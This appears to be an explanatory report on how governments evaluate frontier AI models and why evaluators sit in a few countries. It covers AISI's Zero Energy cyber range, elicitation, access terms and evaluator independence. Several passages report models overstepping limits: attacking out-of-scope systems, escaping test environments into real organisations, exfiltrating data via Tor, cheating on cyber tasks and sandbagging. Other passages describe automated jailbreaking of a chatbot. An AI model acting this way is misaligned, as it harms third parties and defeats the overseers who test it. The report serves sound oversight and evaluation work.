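# The concentration of AI evaluation expertise in a few countries and what it means for governments

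## What does it take to evaluate a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. At the end of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra clearly qualifies. An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Governments want such tests because a model that can help a company find flaws in its network can also help a thief find them. They also want tests of their own because otherwise they have only the developer's account to rely on.

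Few governments can evaluate a frontier AI model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers themselves, or institutions in a few well-resourced countries, hold most of the infrastructure for rigorous evaluation. Evaluation covers several different jobs, and the details of that work explain this concentration.

### What the tests measure

Some evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers have good reason to run these with the model's safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

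To test a model's safeguards, evaluators leave them on and try to break them. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, a reporter described watching four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, do this to a chatbot that had declined to help with a biological weapon. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and eventually it answered. The time a break takes is one measure of how strong the safeguards are. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the science ministry that houses the institute.

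Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model security work in a simulation and watched whether it attacked only the systems it had permission to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI identified the main weakness of the finding, which is that the model may have acted differently because it picked up signs that the environment was a simulation.

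Tests of a model's capabilities, its safeguards and whether it stays within its instructions cannot substitute for one another. A very capable model with strong safeguards poses a different problem from a weaker model that acts outside its instructions, and a government that has tested only for capability will not know which problem it faces.

### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a capability test called Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

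According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff begin by working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, the government's cyber defence agency) and other security partners to identify attacks that could do serious damage. They then define what a model would have to be able to do to make those attacks possible, and how much expertise a person would need to draw out those capabilities. This stage requires threat specialists and access to secrets, but almost no computing power. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the need for secrets as one reason to have a state evaluator, arguing that only governments can test for national security risks because the tests depend on very sensitive knowledge.

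Evaluators then have to build the cyber range. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research zones, and the model's task was to gain administrative control of the research zone. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted route to the goal. This stage requires network engineers and professional attackers, and the computing runs on ordinary servers. Ready-made substitutes are scarce. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, describes the lack of open and reproducible ranges as a constraint on the whole field. Its team also had to build a second set of tools to deploy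 the tasks, run the models and verify the results.

A score also needs a baseline, usually human performance. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI grades the difficulty of its shorter cyber tasks by how long a human expert would take, up to 12 hours for the longest, and credits a model with a given task length when it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, an earlier range consisting of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Setting these baselines takes experienced professionals but hardly any AI computing. Human time is harder to estimate for Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no list of steps to time. The most important comparison there is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt.

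Next, AISI needed access to the models, and the terms of that access matter a good deal. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, which is roughly what any paying customer can do. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's parameters and its internal activity as it computes. Pre-release access, which may be black-box or white-box, lets a tester in before launch, when the findings can still change the product. A range test needs only black-box access, but the safeguards must be off, and for a closed model only the developer can arrange that.

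Other questions require deeper access to the model. AISI's researchers worry about sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms, and one remedy they are investigating is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. They also use privileged access to companies' fine-tuning services, which lets them train a model further. Drawing on an existing standard for third-party evaluators, Adan and colleagues say that credible work requires at least open-ended querying and ideally access to internals. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester needs only the hardware, not anyone's permission. Getting access to a closed model requires officials and lawyers as much as engineers. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts, rarely visible to the public, that let developers substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope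 and publication.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It requires computing power and machine-learning engineers, who often have little time when they test a model before its release. In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt at The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a tester with a tenth of the budget would have found it less capable.

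AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At those medians, the 23 completed runs cost less than $7,000 in tokens, which is very little compared with five months of specialists' time. Computing power can still be a real constraint on evaluators, especially for white-box work and further training, and AISI has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers.

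Models sometimes succeed at a task by breaking its rules, so evaluators can't score a run only by its outcome, such as whether the model took control of a network. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five frontier models on a set of cyber tasks and found that every one broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. Asking them afterwards did not reliably reveal this, so someone has to review the records of the runs, with help from automated tools that may miss cases.

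Evaluators also have to contain the model they are testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's cyber evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, responded that developers need real-time oversight and that detection after the fact will not be enough. A government that wants to run such tests therefore needs its own security engineers before it starts.

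### Reading and reporting the result

Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real attack, so the result of twelve out of twelve is less conclusive than it sounds. There were no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which worked badly with the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today, and a setup error let the models start from further inside than AISI intended. However, better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might each have improved the models' performance, and AISI described its findings as a floor. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, so even its builders had misjudged its difficulty.

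Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, though he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. These judgements come from the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations run their systems, which is not in the test data. A foreign government with the same technical report would have to supply the equivalent knowledge itself.

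AISI published a technical report with its caveats, and the NCSC published advice alongside it to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

### Institutes, regulators, companies and non-profits

An AI safety or security institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British government founded the best-known one, AISI, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. AISI's founding paper states that it is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that its American counterpart, the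 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no direct regulatory powers either. Both work with developers through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, under one such agreement, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, wants an AI regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm appears. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's complaint that AISI has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to enforcement. Separating testing from enforcement arguably has a benefit, since a company may show more to a tester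 who cannot fine it, but the company can also stop cooperating.

A developer's internal testers are closest to the model and can work on it long before outsiders, but they follow the company's own rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI's staff tested the forthcoming Astra against thresholds that OpenAI had written, and the company announced that it could not rule out its own "critical" level of cyber capability. It tightened security and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. OpenAI handled this fairly well, but it made the decision itself at each point.

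Non-profit evaluators such as METR, an American research group, are separate from both companies and governments and can provide a useful cross-check. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's February 2026 figure for cyber tasks was 4.7 months. Non-profits have no legal power and ordinarily no access to secret intelligence. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors, both non-profit and commercial, to do much of the work, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for the expertise and speed it requires.

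### Independence, governance capacity and monitoring

An evaluator outside the company must still meet three conditions to be independent, according to Adan and colleagues. First, evaluators need the freedom to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. Second, they need the practical ability to run and repeat tests. Third, they need continuity, meaning institutions and resources that last from one model to the next. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another, for instance by publishing freely while depending on computing credits that a provider may withdraw.

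AISI seems to do well on the first condition, since it publishes unwelcome findings about the companies it works with. It is weaker on the other two than its reputation suggests. It owns Zero Energy and can rerun it at any time, but only on a closed model that a developer agrees to supply with the safeguards off. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which suggests that it had gone without access for a time.

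Governance capacity is a government's practical ability to make, check and enforce decisions about AI, and evaluation is part of the checking. Britain currently has much more ability to check than to enforce. A country with a strict AI law and no evaluators would have the opposite problem.

Security monitoring is a government's continuing watch for AI capabilities, incidents and thefts that threaten national security. The main difference from evaluation is that it never ends. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second range, a simulated industrial control system. By May, a newer version had solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, and AISI warned that large jumps in capability do not always require a new release. Monitoring also uses evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide. Prime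 Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The reports came from public bodies and private companies, but Burnham gave no breakdown.

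## How far do the skills for building and evaluating models overlap?

The skills for building and evaluating models overlap heavily when evaluators get a model to perform and measure what it does, but less when they choose what to test for and decide what a result means. An engineer who improves coding agents at an AI company would recognise much of the work behind Zero Energy, because product developers and evaluators both have to get models to use tools properly, keep long runs going and work out why runs fail. The same engineer would be much less useful for deciding which attacks matter most to Britain, or for judging whether an answer about biology would help someone in a laboratory.

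### Skills that builders and evaluators share

Developers train a finished model further to make it more helpful, suit it to a particular job or teach it to refuse. Evaluators use the same methods to remove refusals and find out what somebody else could turn the model into. This matters most for open-weight models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that if users can retrain a model for harmful purposes, evaluators need the same access to build an informative test. They say this sometimes applies to closed models too, because the parameters could leak. If evaluators cannot train models, elicitation suffers because they measure the model as the developer supplied it, which may be far from what an attacker could make of it.

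Agents need an environment to act in and a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and controls when it gets another turn. AI companies build both to train and sell agents. When an evaluator builds them badly, the score no longer measures the model's ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes how agent tests depend on many pieces of software, which creates many opportunities for bugs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that no model could solve because someone had misconfigured it. A tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model. One model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

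Containment is part of the same skill, and AISI has had trouble with it as well. In July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. This made the tests more realistic, because a capable attacker would have the internet too, but also more dangerous. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

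Running large computing jobs takes skill as well as money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 398 tasks, five times each under two conditions, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. They reran every attempt in which a single call to a model took longer than 90 minutes, whereas a less careful team would have recorded those timeouts as failures by the model. AISI says that every serious team has had to develop its supporting systems from scratch, and that this work is mostly invisible. The systems include isolated machines for untrusted code, auditable connections to the companies' models, and supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models.

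Both kinds of team also need statistics to tell a real difference from luck. Without statistics, a team that runs a test perfectly can still easily report noise as progress or miss a real change. For example, five attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 100 results, but these provide much less information about a model's general ability than single attempts at 100 different tasks. AISI has released HiBayES, a tool for data with this kind of structure, and optstop, which adds runs where an estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

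The last shared skill is reading evidence about how a developer trained its model. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from earlier models. Its tests put the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, between 75 and 350 minutes of human work. But METR's judgement also relied on there being no change in architecture or training incentives that mattered for risk. It got sensitive information from OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Someone who had never trained a model could have run the tasks and reported that the model failed them, but would have struggled to say which changes in training were important. They would therefore have had little basis for saying that the model, or its next version, was unlikely to be dangerous.

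Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) cite a precedent from aviation in *Position*. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes, and the agency wrongly classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so expertise alone might not have prevented the mistake.

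### How elicitation works

The skills overlap most in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it misread the instructions, used a tool badly, lost track of its earlier steps, refused, or ran out of tokens. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, because an attacker could fix the other problems.

An elicitation team first measures the model's baseline score with a simple prompt and standard tools. It then reads the records of failed runs and changes whatever seems to have limited the model's performance. The easiest changes are to the prompt, such as asking the model to plan or break the task into parts. The team can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's outputs are. It can add a command line or internet access, or build a scaffold that makes the model check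 and revise its work. It can generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. More extensive changes include further training and removing safeguards.

This tuning can inflate the score, because a team may fit its set-up to the particular tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives the usual remedy in machine learning, which is to tune on one set of tasks and take the final measurement on another.

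Evaluators must also decide whose abilities they are imitating. If a government fears an inexperienced criminal, a highly engineered scaffold will overstate the danger, and AISI suggested taking prompts from recorded interactions between real novices and AI systems. If the government fears a foreign intelligence service, evaluators should get the best performance they can from the model. A company building a product makes the same adjustments but usually stops when the agent is reliable at an acceptable price, while an evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker has to keep going.

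AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and reports that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a country can't count on buying a method once and reusing it. AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

Outside evaluators also have little time. In 2024 AISI expected quick automated tests to take a few days, tests with manual elicitation one to two weeks, and the most intensive work several weeks. It also wanted regular discussions with the company staff who knew the model best, including about which elicitation techniques worked. Even a strong outside team starts out knowing less about the model than the developer's own team.

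### How much the set-up changes the score

The best controlled evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI. They deliberately used simple methods. They gave models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, summarised earlier work when a model's memory filled up, and let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They told models whether each answer was right in only one of two conditions. The six models in the main experiment dated from May 2025 to March 2026.

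| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
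| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Published tests on the two software benchmarks already use generous budgets, so the small gains there do not mean that budgets are irrelevant. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a far larger one made almost no difference, so more computing does not always raise a low score.

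Part of the improvement comes from the scoring rules. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, and scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right and by 9.3 points when it was not. Whether it is fair to give the model that feedback depends on the threat. A hacker generally finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone asking for advice about an unfamiliar subject may never know which of five answers to trust.

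In cyber security, the token budget has a large effect on test results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the newest models' estimated time horizon on its shorter cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at AISI's usual 80% success rate. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated from tests at the smaller budget that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so the true doubling time is probably shorter. A government that saved money by testing with small token budgets would underestimate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

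Evaluations are cheap only in relative terms. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, trying 100 tasks five times each costs about $5,000 per model. Costs grow quickly beyond that, since AISI found that the token budget must double each time to add about the same number of points.

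Further training can also raise scores with little computing power. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an open-weight coding model using at most eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, or the equivalent. They tried allowing more attempts and longer ones, automatically revising the prompts and the agent's workflow, and training the model on its own successful solutions to practice tasks. On one set of security puzzles, the score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, without help from a stronger model or a human expert. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students and the model is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a frontier model.

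These experiments varied the set-up but kept the same team. They show that the set-up matters enormously in some fields, but they do not measure how much better a developer's engineers would do than a competent newcomer. Much of the gain came from larger budgets and repeated attempts, which require money and knowing that they matter. The experiments therefore do not establish that only people who have built frontier models can properly elicit those models' capabilities.

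### How elicitation can reverse a conclusion

Suppose a government treats any model that solves at least 40 of 100 cyber tasks as a serious concern. One team tests a model with a standard prompt, a few tools and a small token budget, and it solves 20 tasks. A more skilled team fixes the scaffold, raises the token budget and lets the model check its own work, and the same model solves 45. The first team tells its minister there is no cause for concern, and the second recommends restrictions.

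The first team could not detect its error with ordinary statistics. If the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that the government cares about, 20 successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%, well below the 40% threshold. That interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for a poor set-up, so adding more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. The skilled team's 45 successes give an interval of roughly 35% to 55%, so it cannot be certain that the true rate is above 40% and should run more tasks.

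A gap of 25 percentage points is plausible. In its March 2026 work, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, an increase that AISI says could cross a threshold relevant to risk.

The threshold needs a definition of "solved". If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A government that counts a task as solved after any success will therefore get a much higher total than one that uses the average success rate. Counting any success is the right measure when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but it is too pessimistic when a single failure would alert the victim.

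Cheating can reverse the conclusion again. If the model had looked up the answers to 6 of its 45 solved tasks, its total without cheating would be 39. Cheating had a larger effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts gave a third estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of these figures robust. METR has as much experience with this kind of test as anyone, so better elicitation would not have settled which estimate was right.

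### What training models does not teach

Evaluating a model's risks requires someone who can recognize a dangerous answer. Thurnherr and colleagues treat expertise in the risk as a separate criterion for choosing who should develop a test, because even a simple set of questions about virology can require a specialist. They also think people overestimate the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk can use non-sensitive questions, such as ones about troubleshooting laboratory methods. A country with good biologists and no frontier AI company could contribute a great deal to this work.

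Scoring also requires subject experts, because an engineer can build an automated grader but cannot write the rubric. AISI's 2024 account describes experts writing rubrics that list what a correct answer must contain. A language model then grades the answers, and AISI calibrates it against scores from human experts.

Some of the most useful tests are experiments on people. An uplift study measures whether people with an AI system do better at a task than people with only existing tools, such as internet search. The designers have to decide how much time to give participants, how to motivate them and how to choose a task that is informative without being harmful. Those are problems for social scientists and clinical researchers. Language experts and lawyers also have a role, because what counts as defamation or incitement to violence, for example, depends on the country and on local usage.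 Contreras (2025) writes in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* that engineers who build AI systems often lack the policy, ethical or specialist knowledge to assess the wider risks of their own models.

A government might also hope to get by with less expertise because judging a result can be easier than producing one. In many cyber tests, for example, a model succeeds by finding a string of characters, called a flag, hidden in a target system. Mathematics and programming tasks often come with code that checks the answer. If a foreign institute reports that a model broke into a simulated network, a small team with access to the records could probably confirm it.

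Claims that a model cannot do something are much harder to check than claims that it can. If a developer says that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, there is no successful attack to inspect. Evaluators can only check the claim properly by trying hard to make the model do it, which requires the full set of elicitation skills. Governments most need to check this kind of claim, because companies have an interest in reporting that a model is safe enough to sell. Claims of success are also hard to check when the result doesn't prove itself. On open-ended questions the judge needs to know the subject, and on any task the judge needs to rule out cheating.

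### Whether evaluators share the developers' blind spots

Evaluators who trained in AI companies may also have learned to overlook some harms. Gaikwad (2026) makes this argument about safety benchmarks in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. People who write a test choose a list of harms that reflects their own language, law and institutions, and the test will rarely reveal a harm that isn't on the list. Gaikwad's remedy is to bring in evaluators who know the places where people will use the system. This concern is different from a conflict of interest, since a completely honest evaluator can have the same blind spot.

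Gaikwad supports the argument with cases from other fields. In the early 1990s, academic cryptographers concentrated on mathematical weaknesses, while nearly all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedure. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so doctors learned about doses and side effects mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

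The medical cases are persuasive evidence about who the subjects of a test should be, but weaker evidence about who should run it. The cryptography case is also less clear-cut than Gaikwad suggests. Gaikwad credits people from outside the original community with later finding ways to recover secret keys by timing a computer or provoking hardware errors. But those researchers published at the cryptographers' own leading conferences, so the field was able to correct itself at least in part. And a collection of cases in which insiders missed something cannot show how often they do.

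Gaikwad also ran a small experiment that put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English requests and 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translated ones. The statistical test gives p = 0.0013, but it treats the 375 answers as independent although they come from the same 75 requests, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies. A small AI classifier labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The model is also small and old. The experiment still shows quite well that a perfect score in English does not guarantee safe answers in other languages.

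Gaikwad dropped a group of requests for copyrighted song lyrics because the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting these failures as refusals would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English. Noticing this problem takes some knowledge of both Yoruba and models.

Developers fix problems that users report, and Gaikwad accepts that this has probably helped. A 2023 study of GPT-4 found that requests in languages other than English got past its safeguards 79% of the time. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so reports of harm elsewhere are less likely to reach the people who could act on them. Evaluators who share the developers' background can still be useful. CAISI, for example, found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. This suggests that people with experience of building models are good at finding familiar kinds of failure,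 but that a team made up only of them will have gaps. Institutes that hire mainly from AI companies should worry about these gaps even when their hires are excellent.

### Open tools and automated evaluators

Free software has already removed a lot of the engineering work, so a new institute can now run respectable tests far sooner than AISI could in 2023. AISI publishes its testing framework, Inspect, and more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and in June 2026 it added a playbook on the infrastructure around them. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, switched from its own framework to AISI's after a three-month trial because the features it wanted would have taken months to build. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a personal computer.

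A team new to evaluation can download the software and still run the evaluations badly. If it accepts the default budget, the model may solve only 20 tasks out of 100, and the team can't tell from the software whether the low score reflects the model or the settings. The software also doesn't include secret tasks or access to unreleased models.

AI can take over some of the remaining work. Contreras developed a commercial tool that reads a written policy, generates requests designed to make a model break it, and grades the answers. This lets someone who understands privacy law set up a test with only a little programming. Across 20 models, the average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. These figures come from the tool's developer, and the lower score could result from strict wording or a harsh grader as well as from unsafe models. Contreras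 checked the grader against human judgements on part of the data, and a government using such a tool would need to repeat that check for its own policies.

Automated attackers also find more weaknesses than human testers, and more cheaply, on several standard benchmarks. Gaikwad does not dispute this but argues that it applies only to harms already on the list. A government could reasonably automate that search and assign its scarce experts to extending the list.

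But automation also creates work, because people have to check its results. For example, AISI uses a language model to spot cheating. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and measured its misses against examples people had found by hand, and they still review records manually before publishing a capability result. AISI expects these methods may become less effective as models improve.

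Agents that conduct whole evaluations would be harder still to check. AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous in work where success is difficult to verify, such as AI safety and security research. An agent that searches poorly for a dangerous ability and one that searches well can both report finding nothing. One way to tell them apart is to plant something for them to find. AISI has used an auditing game, an exercise in which one side hides a behaviour and the other looks for it, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model hides an ability. A government could test its automated evaluators in the same way, but it would need someone who knows how to train models to make one that hides an ability.

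## Where do the evaluators work, and why in so few countries?

Outside the companies that build frontier models, most of the people known to evaluate them for a living work in the United States or Britain. There are probably only a few hundred of these evaluators. They are far more concentrated than AI researchers in general, who work in many countries. China builds more models than any country except the United States, but little is public about who tests its models.

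### Models

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that picks models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or are widely cited. A model counts towards a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some models are counted twice.

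Not all notable models are frontier models, and a small, much-cited one adds as much to a country's total as OpenAI's best. The totals may also not reflect where people work. Google released 12 notable models and Britain's total is one, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Chinese developers are at the frontier if the frontier includes models up to a year behind the best. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

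### Computing power

Epoch AI has counted computing power in several ways, and China's share depends heavily on the method.

| What the count covers | United States | China | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips ended up since 2022, from customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | Shipments with false or missing records |
| Where large clusters of chips stood in May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Systems that nobody outside could verify |
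| Who owned the leading chips at the end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | Smuggled chips |

The newest figures are the customs figures from October 2026, which appear in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include chips that China makes itself. The American ownership figure is a minimum because it covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in the cluster data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

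Smuggling could explain part of the gap between the Chinese figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, adding smuggled chips would raise China's share of ownership from 5% to roughly 7.5%. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under American export controls. None of the Chinese totals include this rented computing.

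ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford research that found data centres for advanced AI in only 32 countries and none in more than 150 others. The lack of data centres hinders building frontier models more than testing them, because an evaluator with black-box access uses the developer's computers.

### Researchers

The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, followed by India with 50,460, Germany with 48,520, Britain with 34,370 and Canada with 31,450. Stanford HAI took these numbers from Zeki, a data company that finds people through their research, data and models. The numbers are large enough to cover a broad workforce more than an elite, and they probably miss engineers at AI companies who publish nothing. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, with about 110 for every 100,000 people, compared with 65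 in the United States.

The biggest gap is China, which Zeki does not cover, though publications give some idea of its position. Chinese institutions accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. China and the United States together produced most of the hundred, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest that draws on the same Stanford report.

Having many AI researchers does not guarantee frontier models. The eight EU countries among the leading countries in Zeki's data have about 120,500 authors and inventors, more than half the American total, but the EU produced only one notable model in 2025, from France. South Korea produced five, with fewer than 6,000 authors and inventors. If the EU lacks evaluators, a general shortage of AI researchers is probably not the reason.

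### Evaluators

Using public information about the main organisations, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and AISI more than 100 technical staff. If AISI counts as 100, the three total 136 to 170 people. The rest of the estimate has to cover CAISI and the smaller groups, for which the paper gives no figures.

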